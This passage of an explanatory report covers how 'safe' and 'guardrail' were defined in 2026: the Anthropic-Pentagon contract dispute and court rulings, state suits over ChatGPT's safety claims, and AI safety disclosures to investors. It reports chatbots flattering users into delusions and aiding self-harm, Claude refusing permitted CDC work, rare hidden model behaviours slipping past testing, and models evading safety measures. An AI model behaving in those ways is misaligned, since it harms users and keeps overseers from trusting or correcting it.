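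Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, was still emailing Amodei about the contract's wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

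### Three ways to write the limit

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department hours after the break between Anthropic and the Department. It published extracts from the agreement, and a few days later it strengthened the passage on surveillance. The table quotes Anthropic and the Department and paraphrases OpenAI.

| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No "mass surveillance of Americans" |
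| Department of War | "Any lawful use" | "Any lawful use" |
| OpenAI | Any lawful purpose, but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | Any lawful purpose, but no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data |

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review many of these systems before development and again before use. A commander could exercise that judgment by choosing the area and time of an attack, without approving each target. OpenAI's restriction therefore excludes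 less than it first seems to, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control.

US law has no general definition of mass surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without warrants, a practice the ruling did not address.

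The next table applies each wording to some hypothetical uses. The answers are likely readings, and a court could disagree with several of them.

| Use | Anthropic | Department | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a foreign army's messages | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suggesting targets, each of which an officer checks and approves | Probably allowed | Allowed if the strike is lawful | Probably allowed |
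| Directing a drone that finds and attacks people on its own | Forbidden | Allowed if the weapon passes review and its use obeys the law of war | Depends on whether policy requires human control |
| Shooting down missiles automatically to defend a ship | Unclear | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Searching one American's messages under a court order | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Profiling millions of Americans from purchased location data | Forbidden | Possibly allowed | Forbidden |

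Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether it covers ship defence systems, which pick their own targets but aim at missiles, not people. The word "mass" is similarly unclear. Tracking ten million people is mass surveillance and tracking ten suspects is not, but the word alone does not establish whether tracking 50,000 phones near a demonstration counts.

Purchased data is the clearest example of what was at stake. Anthropic's restriction would not limit the Department any further if existing law already forbade this use of it. If the law allows the use, "any lawful use" does too, and only a further restriction would prevent it.

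### Three kinds of limit, one word

The two sides also used "guardrail" for different things. In a January essay about surveillance and autonomous weapons, Amodei called for "guardrails" against governments' abuse of AI. Michael was worried about the software, and his memorandum justifying the designation cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

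The restrictions existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Department's prompts. An analyst who asked Claude to profile a million Americans would have broken the terms, but Anthropic would probably not have found out.

A model's trained refusals operate without human monitoring, and they can block work that the contract permits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts because it had been trained to be cautious about certain subjects. The agency did not object to the terms of use, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

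Technical controls on deployment are another kind of guardrail. The commercial version of Claude has software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The government version's software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. OpenAI said it would run its own safety software on a cloud-only deployment, with cleared staff involved. In a memo to employees, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to a rival, so his opinion deserves some caution, but outsiders could test the claim by trying forbidden tasks on the deployed system and counting how many succeed.

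If Anthropic had signed the "lawful use" clause, its model might still have refused to choose human targets, leaving the Department with a contractual right it could not exercise. The Department made much the same point in court, arguing that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" whatever the contract said. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared Anthropic.

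Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch". A deployed model does not change, and the Department and cloud providers test each new version before approving it. But the Department will want new versions, which Anthropic trains. Testing would easily catch a model that refuses every tenth military request, but if a hidden behaviour appeared in one in 100,000 prompts, a 1,000-prompt test would have only about a 1% chance of finding it. Testing any developer's model has the same limit, and the government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than other "black box" models.

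### The case for each side

The government's main argument is a democratic one, that voters choose the president and Congress and courts can review what they do, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's managers. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal, argued that a supplier's power to withhold or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm (AFPI's summary of its brief). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company" (reported by MeriTalk).

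The Department also worried that an officer with two minutes to respond to an attack couldn't wait for a supplier's approval. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either restriction. The government also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

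Anthropic accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Until recently, an agency that bought millions of location records needed many analysts to make sense of them. If an analyst takes an hour to read one person's file, a million files would take about 500 people a year. A model could read them in days, under the same laws on buying data.

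Anthropic's other argument was that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A developer is well placed to judge this because it has seen how its model fails. Amodei also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier, which makes it hard to describe the company as holding the military hostage.

The government has the better claim to set permanent limits on the armed forces, and Anthropic's argument about gaps in the law is a reason for Congress to act. But a company may also decide what it sells. Most customers who dislike a supplier's terms buy from someone else, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. The designation went much further than switching suppliers, so the courts had to consider whether a restriction written openly into a contract could count as a threat to national security.

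### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. Both laws define "supply chain risk", but in different words.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
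| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

The D.C. Circuit's majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with no bad motive required, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version or enforces a restriction. The majority wrote that the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also held that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

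Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that words like "sabotage" limited the law to deceptive, intentionally subversive acts, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's definition could also cover companies outside AI, such as a satellite company that refused to let the military use its images for one purpose, if the Department thought the refusal unreasonable.

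The two courts could both be right about the definitions, because the laws differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. They disagreed more directly about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and that the government went on working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The D.C. Circuit found that the Department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because of its views on AI regulation.

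On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation however it ends.

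A court victory for Anthropic would not restore the usage restrictions. Judge Lin's order leaves the Department free to choose its suppliers, and Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude.

### What better definitions could have settled

Clearer wording could have removed some of the disagreement. The contract could have barred Claude from choosing human targets unless a trained operator approved each one. This would have allowed automatic missile defence but not drones that hunt people without that approval. For surveillance, the parties could have banned combining data on more than 1,000 Americans without a court order. They could also have agreed on emergency exceptions in advance, so that officers would not have to call Anthropic. Michael's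 email of 4 March suggests that agreement on some wording of this kind was possible.

A shared test would have helped with the argument about reliability. Suppose trials showed that Claude picks the wrong target once in 200 attempts and human crews once in 150. The Department could say that Claude is safer. Anthropic could reply that human crews make different mistakes from one another, while a flaw in one model could affect all the drones running it at the same time.

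Defining a usage limit cannot settle who gets to change it later. If a contract forbids what "Department policy" forbids, the Department can loosen the limit by rewriting the policy. OpenAI said its agreement refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, which would prevent this. But fixing the terms at signing also binds the Department to rules that elected leaders may later want to change, which is close to Hegseth's objection to Anthropic's terms.

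## Safety promises to consumers

A parent choosing a chatbot for a 14-year-old has little more to go on than the company's own description, whereas the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and had lawyers to argue over the contract. Nine US states are now suing OpenAI over whether its descriptions of ChatGPT are true.

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight attorneys general coordinated their suits and share lawyers, and that their complaints share long passages. But each state filed separately in its own courts, so nine courts could reach different conclusions about what "safe" means.

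### What OpenAI told people

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) challenges the four statements in the table. It opens with a screenshot containing the words in the first row, according to Mealey's *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The last column lists evidence that could help a court.

| Statement | Florida's objection | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
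| ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" | OpenAI tested its GPT-4o model for one week instead of months, to launch before Google | Records of the tests and of what OpenAI did about the results |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power and provided 1% to 2% | Records of computing use |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | ChatGPT can encourage self-harm and dependency, and the free version does not check age | Test conversations on new teenage accounts with unchanged settings |
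| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT invents court cases and gives wrong tax advice | Error rates on legal, tax and medical questions |

In the October suits, the states also object to the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, which they see as part of a false appearance of safety.

US courts usually excuse vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, because reasonable people don't rely on them. "Core to our mission" comes close to puffery. "By default" is more specific, because it promises protection to a teenager whose parents have changed no settings. But "helps keep" weakens the promise, since ChatGPT's safeguards would still help if they stopped only ten of every 100 dangerous conversations. Most parents would expect them to stop more, but there is no agreed figure for how many.

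### The harms alleged

Florida's most serious allegations concern deaths. The state alleges that ChatGPT helped 16-year-old Adam Raine plan his suicide and told a Texas teenager who later died that he could safely combine two drugs. The state also alleges that ChatGPT answered questions about guns and busy times on campus from a student who then killed two people and injured six at Florida State University.

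Other allegations concern delusions. Over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern encryption. Florida and the eight other states also allege poor financial advice, damage to critical thinking and the improper collection of children's data. The October suits add allegations about AI agents that break into other companies' systems, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

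One product could be safe in some of these ways and dangerous in others. For example, a model might refuse every question about explosives but still agree with a user who thinks his mother is spying on him. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who agreed to this would need a test of alignment, and the industry has not settled on one.

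### What a state has to prove

Florida makes ten claims. The table shows the main legal tests it relies on.

| Claim | What the court asks | What is unclear for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Was a statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment? | What a reasonable parent takes "safe" to mean |
| Unfairness | Was the injury substantial, greater than the benefits, and one that consumers could not reasonably avoid? | How to weigh rare deaths against everyday usefulness |
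| Design defect, by consumer expectations | Did the product perform less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use? | What people expect from a conversation that lasts for weeks |
| Design defect, by risk and benefit | Do the design's dangers outweigh its benefits? | Whether to count all users or only vulnerable ones |
| Design defect, by alternative design | Could a reasonable alternative have reduced the harm? | Which alternative, and how much safer it would be |
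| Failure to warn | Did the company adequately warn of the risks? | Whether "ChatGPT can make mistakes" covers a risk of suicide |

A clear warning could defeat a deception claim but leave a design claim intact, because disclosing a danger does not fix the design. Conversely, a company that advertised a fairly safe chatbot as completely safe could lose on deception alone. Suing over statements also gives companies a reason to say less about safety, which would leave parents with even less information.

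Florida's argument about alternative designs is rather vague. The state proposes a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" and with more safety testing. A specific change would be easier to judge. For example, an expert could test ChatGPT with and without its memory of past chats on the same 1,000 conversations. If removing memory cut dangerous replies from 12 to three and left the chatbot about as useful, Florida would have good evidence of a better design.

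The maximum penalty also depends on how a violation is defined. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If ten advertisements misled a million users, the maximum would be $100,000 if each advertisement counts as a violation and $10 billion if each misled user does.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Both statements could be true without refuting the states' allegations, because the best protections in an industry may still be inadequate and Florida can win without showing that a perfect chatbot is possible.

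The timing of the allegations helps OpenAI more. Florida says Raine and Brooks both used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released several newer models. In August the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that all the states' allegations may predate that launch.

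A failure in 2025 is strong evidence about whether OpenAI was careless that year, but weak evidence about whether today's product "helps keep teens safe". The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. In October, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media gave them some support, finding that some of the teen version's protections don't work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company can offer a safe product for teenagers.

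### One reply or a hundred

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. This matters for the lawsuits because both Raine and Brooks had very long conversations with ChatGPT.

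A safeguard has more chances to fail in a long conversation, even if it does not weaken. If it fails in 1% of dangerous exchanges, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure over 100 such exchanges is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the failure rate rises to 5% after the first 50 exchanges, the chance is about 95%. A test of single replies would show 99% success in both cases.

| | Test of single exchanges | Test of long conversations |
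|---|---|---|
| Method | Send one message and judge the reply | Have a simulated user talk for 100 messages or more, with memory switched on |
| What counts as failure | A dangerous reply | A dangerous reply at any point, or a gradual slide into encouraging a delusion or secrecy from parents |
| Result | Share of replies that fail | Share of conversations that fail, and the change from early to late messages |
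| Main weakness | Misses gradual changes | Costs more, and no two conversations develop in the same way |

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT that consisted mostly of single exchanges. Its researchers sent 60 harmful prompts 20 times each and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. Florida cites this work, along with a study by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark in which simulated teenagers asked several chatbots to support bad ideas. The chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month in 90% of cases, and a relationship with an older teacher in 30%. Those figures combine ChatGPT with other products, so they don't show ChatGPT's own failure rate.

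In October 2025, OpenAI published its own results from more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. That improvement is meaningful because both versions faced the same test. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a separate set of difficult long conversations. Because the two sets contained different conversations, the higher figure does not show that length makes ChatGPT safer.

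OpenAI also chose the test conversations and defined good behaviour, so its 91% can't be compared directly with the campaign group's 53%. Both tests used unusually hard cases, and neither figure measures how likely an ordinary user is to get a harmful reply.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed Brooks's real conversations with ChatGPT and found that it agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. This is only one user, and Adler examined the case because it had gone badly. But it suggests that long tests should count how often a model agrees with the user, because much of the harm came from repeated agreement. A filter that checks for a forbidden sentence could have passed almost every message.

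### Laws that name the duty

Some states have begun to require particular safeguards. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It could plausibly cover ChatGPT because of its memory and friendly manner. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so the bank's agent would be exempt.

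| Subject | What California requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | A published protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services | How often the protocol must work |
| Disclosure | A clear notice that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | Users who know it is a machine and still depend on it |
| Minors | A notice that it is AI, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit material | Users whose age the company does not know |

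A court can check these duties more easily than a promise of safety. If a 15-year-old's account shows no reminder after three hours, the company has probably broken the law, and the court doesn't need to define "safe" to decide that. But a chatbot could give every required notice and still encourage a user's delusion.

Little is known about the law's effect. Companies don't have to start sending the state yearly reports on crisis referrals until July 2027, and those figures will be hard to interpret. A rise from 10,000 referrals to 20,000 could mean that the chatbot recognises distress more often, that more people are using it or that more of them are in distress. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know what happened to users afterwards.

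The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, which takes effect in July 2027, sets penalties of $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per company, or actual damages if those are greater. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, whereas California lets injured users sue. Idaho's current suit relies on more general law. The Act's specific duties may make future cases easier to win, but a $500,000 cap would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size.

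### Would a label help?

A label could give parents the results without making them read a technical report. It might read, "Tested on teenage accounts in September 2026. Dangerous advice in 3 of 1,000 long conversations about self-harm." Parents could compare that with a rival's result on the same test, and a court could compare it with the company's advertising. A minimum standard would go further by keeping a chatbot off teenage accounts if it gave dangerous advice in more than, say, five of the 1,000 conversations.

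Research on food labels gives some reason for optimism. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 60 studies, Shangguan and colleagues found that labels reduced people's energy intake by about 7% and that manufacturers cut the trans fat in labelled products by about 64%. If chatbot labels worked the same way, they could protect teenagers whose parents never read them, because companies would not want to publish a bad number. The comparison is limited because a laboratory can measure trans fat in grams, while two psychologists may disagree about whether a reply encouraged self-harm.

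A label can also reassure people too much. The states argue that the app's existing labels, its 12+ and 13+ ratings, misled parents. A green badge for self-harm safety could lead a parent to trust the chatbot's medical advice, much as a driver might expect too much from a system with "pilot" in its name. Listing what the test didn't cover would help, but many people would look only at the badge.

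Companies may also design for the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption for European cars grew from about 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. A chatbot developer could similarly train its model on the label's published conversations. Secret test questions, like those in AILuminate, would make this harder. Regular checks of real conversations would be better, but they raise privacy problems.

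The objection on behalf of adults is probably the hardest to answer. Rules written for a 14-year-old could stop a novelist from writing about suicide or an adult from asking a frank question about drugs. Separate versions for teenagers and adults avoid this if the company knows which users are adults. If it guesses from behaviour and misclassifies 2% of 100 million adults, two million of them get the teenage version. Checking identity documents would be more accurate but would require collecting more personal data, and the states already accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

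A settlement might produce a minimum standard before any legislature does. Fortune reports that in August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The measures did not bind other companies, and Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI also wants rules that apply to the whole industry. Such rules are in OpenAI's interest, but they would also be better for parents, who would otherwise have to learn which company had settled with which state.

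## What AI companies tell investors about safety

Investors get a much longer account of AI's dangers than parents do, and they have stronger rights to sue if it is misleading. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, 12 days after eight states sued OpenAI over its safety promises. A company must file this form with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the American public, and the form includes a prospectus that describes the business and its risks to possible buyers. Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that about 69,800 of the filing's 240,000 words are about risks.

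Anthropic amended the form three times by 17 November and then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

### What counts as material

A prospectus must cover the company's business, finances and management, and the "material" factors that make its shares risky. In 1976, the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In 1988, it added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on the event's probability and size.

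By this test, even an unlikely AI catastrophe is material. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. At $2 trillion, a 1% chance of an incident that wiped out the company is an expected loss of $20 billion, more than its revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

The materiality test protects investors, so a harm can be terrible for other people and still not be material. If a model did $10 million of damage to people who could not recover any of it from Anthropic, the damage would equal 0.06% of one quarter's revenue. Chakravorti found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and the loss of human skills not at all. He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone else. He has a stake in the idea because he runs a register of 103 AI risks that would be used in such a statement, but the gap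 he describes is real. Delaware law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says its reports so far describe effort more than results.

The SEC does not vouch for what AI companies tell investors about safety. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". If a registration statement contains a materially false or misleading statement, people who bought the shares can later sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

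### What Anthropic disclosed

The table draws on *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The last column lists what an investor would still want to know after reading each statement.

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | Still to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | People inside and outside the company fear that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | How likely does Anthropic think this is? |
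| Safeguards | They are "incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | How often, and with what results? |
| Weapons | Its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons | How much of that help gets past the safeguards? |
| Alignment | Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so its ability to measure alignment "may decline" | How good is the measurement now? |
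| Internal use | Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work | How much of the work do people check? |
| Insurance | The whole industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident | How much cover does Anthropic have? |

Most of these statements are frank for a company trying to sell shares. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice ("Concerns have been raised"). He thinks Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The wording does leave out what Anthropic itself believes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. That is a personal guess about all AI and would be hard to defend in court,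 which may be why a lawyer would prefer the vaguer wording.

The filing also covers Anthropic's safety policy, including the threshold for AI-accelerated research that the company said in November it had met. The policy is voluntary and Anthropic can rewrite it, so investors should not treat it like the conditions of a loan. A borrower that breaks loan conditions may have to repay the money at once.

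Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little say in the policy, and those who think the company is too careless or too careful can do little except sell. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. This structure is meant to keep short-term profit from overriding Anthropic's mission.

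### What caution might cost

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If delaying a model for safety reasons cost it 10% of a quarter's revenue, it would lose $1.7 billion, three times its operating loss. Anthropic has also signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, and would presumably still owe most of it during a pause. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

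Safety positions can create other business risks. Anthropic warned investors of "political backlash" over its stance, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also told them that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

Share prices are a poor guide to how investors judge these risks. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83, nine days after the company said it had met its research threshold. Some buyers may not have read the announcement, and others may have welcomed it because AI that speeds up research could bring better products sooner as well as greater danger.

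### What an investor could check

| Statement | Can an outsider check it? | Can an investor compare it with a rival's? |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion | Largely. Accounting rules define revenue, though nobody had audited the quarterly figures | Yes, if the rival publishes accounts |
| A trust can elect most of the board | Yes, in the company's charter | Yes |
| Attackers have got round the safeguards | Partly, by attacking the public product | Only with the same attacks and the same scoring |
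| Models could help people develop weapons | Partly, from published test results | Poorly, since companies set different thresholds |
| The ability to measure alignment may decline | No, without a figure for how good it is today | No |

OpenAI's prospectus, the obvious comparison, is not public. The company submitted its paperwork privately in June 2026, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported that the share sale had moved to 2027. US rules allow a company to keep a draft confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Alphabet and Microsoft already file annual reports, but those cover advertising, office software and many other things as well as frontier models.

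Even with both documents, an investor could easily draw the wrong conclusion. For example, Anthropic might report 30 safety incidents in a year and OpenAI 10. Anthropic could still have the better record if it counts every web form that a model submits without permission and OpenAI counts only events that hurt someone. The investor would also need to know how much the models were used, because 30 incidents in 300 million hours of agent activity is a lower rate than 10 in 50 million hours.

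### Twenty-six guardrails

Companies that use AI but don't develop it also describe their safety measures to investors. In *AI Guardrails Are the New Black*, Hunter (2026) searched SEC filings in Intelligize, a commercial database, for "guardrails" within seven words of "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 26 instances in 90 days.

That is a small number, given that thousands of companies file reports every quarter. Hunter did not give an earlier count, so the figure does not show whether use of the word is growing. A search for one word also misses companies that write "controls" or "safeguards". Hunter's examples are more useful than the total:

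- Appian, a software company, wrote that effective AI requires "defined guardrails that eliminate errors and hallucinations".
- ICICI Bank listed its guardrails: restricted areas for AI use, human oversight, limits on data access and rules for managing models.
- Immuneering, a drug developer, warned that its business could suffer if it failed to implement guardrails effectively.

An investor could ask ICICI Bank for evidence of each item on its list. Appian's sentence sets a standard that few systems could meet. Guardrails that cut a system's error rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce errors by 90% but not eliminate them. Immuneering's warning would apply to almost any company that uses AI.

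Larger studies suggest that such vagueness is common. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but many of the disclosures were generic or gave no details of how the company reduced the risk. A separate study of more than 7,800 company filings on AI found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. An optimistic filing can be accurate, since many companies benefit from AI, but readers learn little about safety if it mentions only the benefits.

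### When an AI claim is false

US authorities have taken legal action over "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating a company's use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in AI that chose investments. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, had misled investors about how many orders the system could take without human help. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when overseas workers were completing them by hand.

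In each case, investigators could check the claim by finding out whether the AI used the clients' data or by using the records to count the orders that needed a human. But "We have robust guardrails" is as hard to disprove as the vague boasts in consumer advertising.

Cybersecurity cases show the same difference between general and specific statements. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023 after a major hack. A judge dismissed most of the case, including claims about general boasts in press releases and blog posts, but let the SEC pursue claims about specific statements on passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

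A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid a $4 million penalty after the SEC found that it had presented cyberattacks as hypothetical while knowing of two intrusions into its own systems. Anthropic avoids this mistake by telling investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented."

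In December 2023, the SEC began requiring public companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it was material. Some cautious companies also used the new form for attacks they had not found to be material. In May 2024, an SEC official asked them to report those under a different heading so that investors could tell which attacks were material. A reporting rule for AI incidents would have the same problem if it set a deadline but no threshold for how serious an incident must be.

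### What shared definitions would change

Insurers may have the most direct use for common definitions. Suppose the bank wants insurance against false promises by its customer service agent. The agent handles a million conversations a year, and each false promise costs $40 on average.

| What the insurer knows | Error rate | Expected claims per year |
|---|---|---|
| The bank "has guardrails" | Anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | $4,000 to $400,000 |
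| The agent made 10 errors in an agreed test of 10,000 conversations | Probably between 5 and 18 in 10,000 | About $20,000 to $72,000 |

An insurer that has only the first description must charge for something near the worst case or refuse coverage. With the test result, it can charge much less, provided the test conversations resemble real ones.

Many of an insurer's customers may also use the same model. If a faulty update makes 500 banks' agents promise refunds on the same day, all 500 banks will file claims at once. Definitions help even less with catastrophes. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $500 billion loss has an expected cost of only $50 million a year, but somebody must be able to pay $500 billion if it happens. A clear definition could at least settle which events a policy covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments rule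 quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, whichever way they decide.

Shareholders could price risk in a similar way. If good evidence of safety had raised Anthropic's offer price by $1 a share, the sale would have brought in nearly $1 billion more. But investors can't reward a careful company with a higher price if they can't tell it from a careless one.

Common definitions would also affect liability. Suppose a company states in its prospectus that a filter stops 95% of attacks on a named public test, but its own records show 80%. A shareholder who sues can point to a specific false statement, which they could not do if the company had only called the filter "strong".

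Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* argues that companies need guidance on applying existing financial and sustainability standards to AI, not a new reporting standard. The nonprofit has published draft recommendations for all industries. The argument seems right for questions such as which board committee oversees AI, but it is less convincing for safeguards, because no general reporting standard specifies how testers should attack a filter or what counts as a successful attack. Sustainability raters often disagree about the same company, even though sustainability reporting is much older than AI reporting.

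### Reasons to say less

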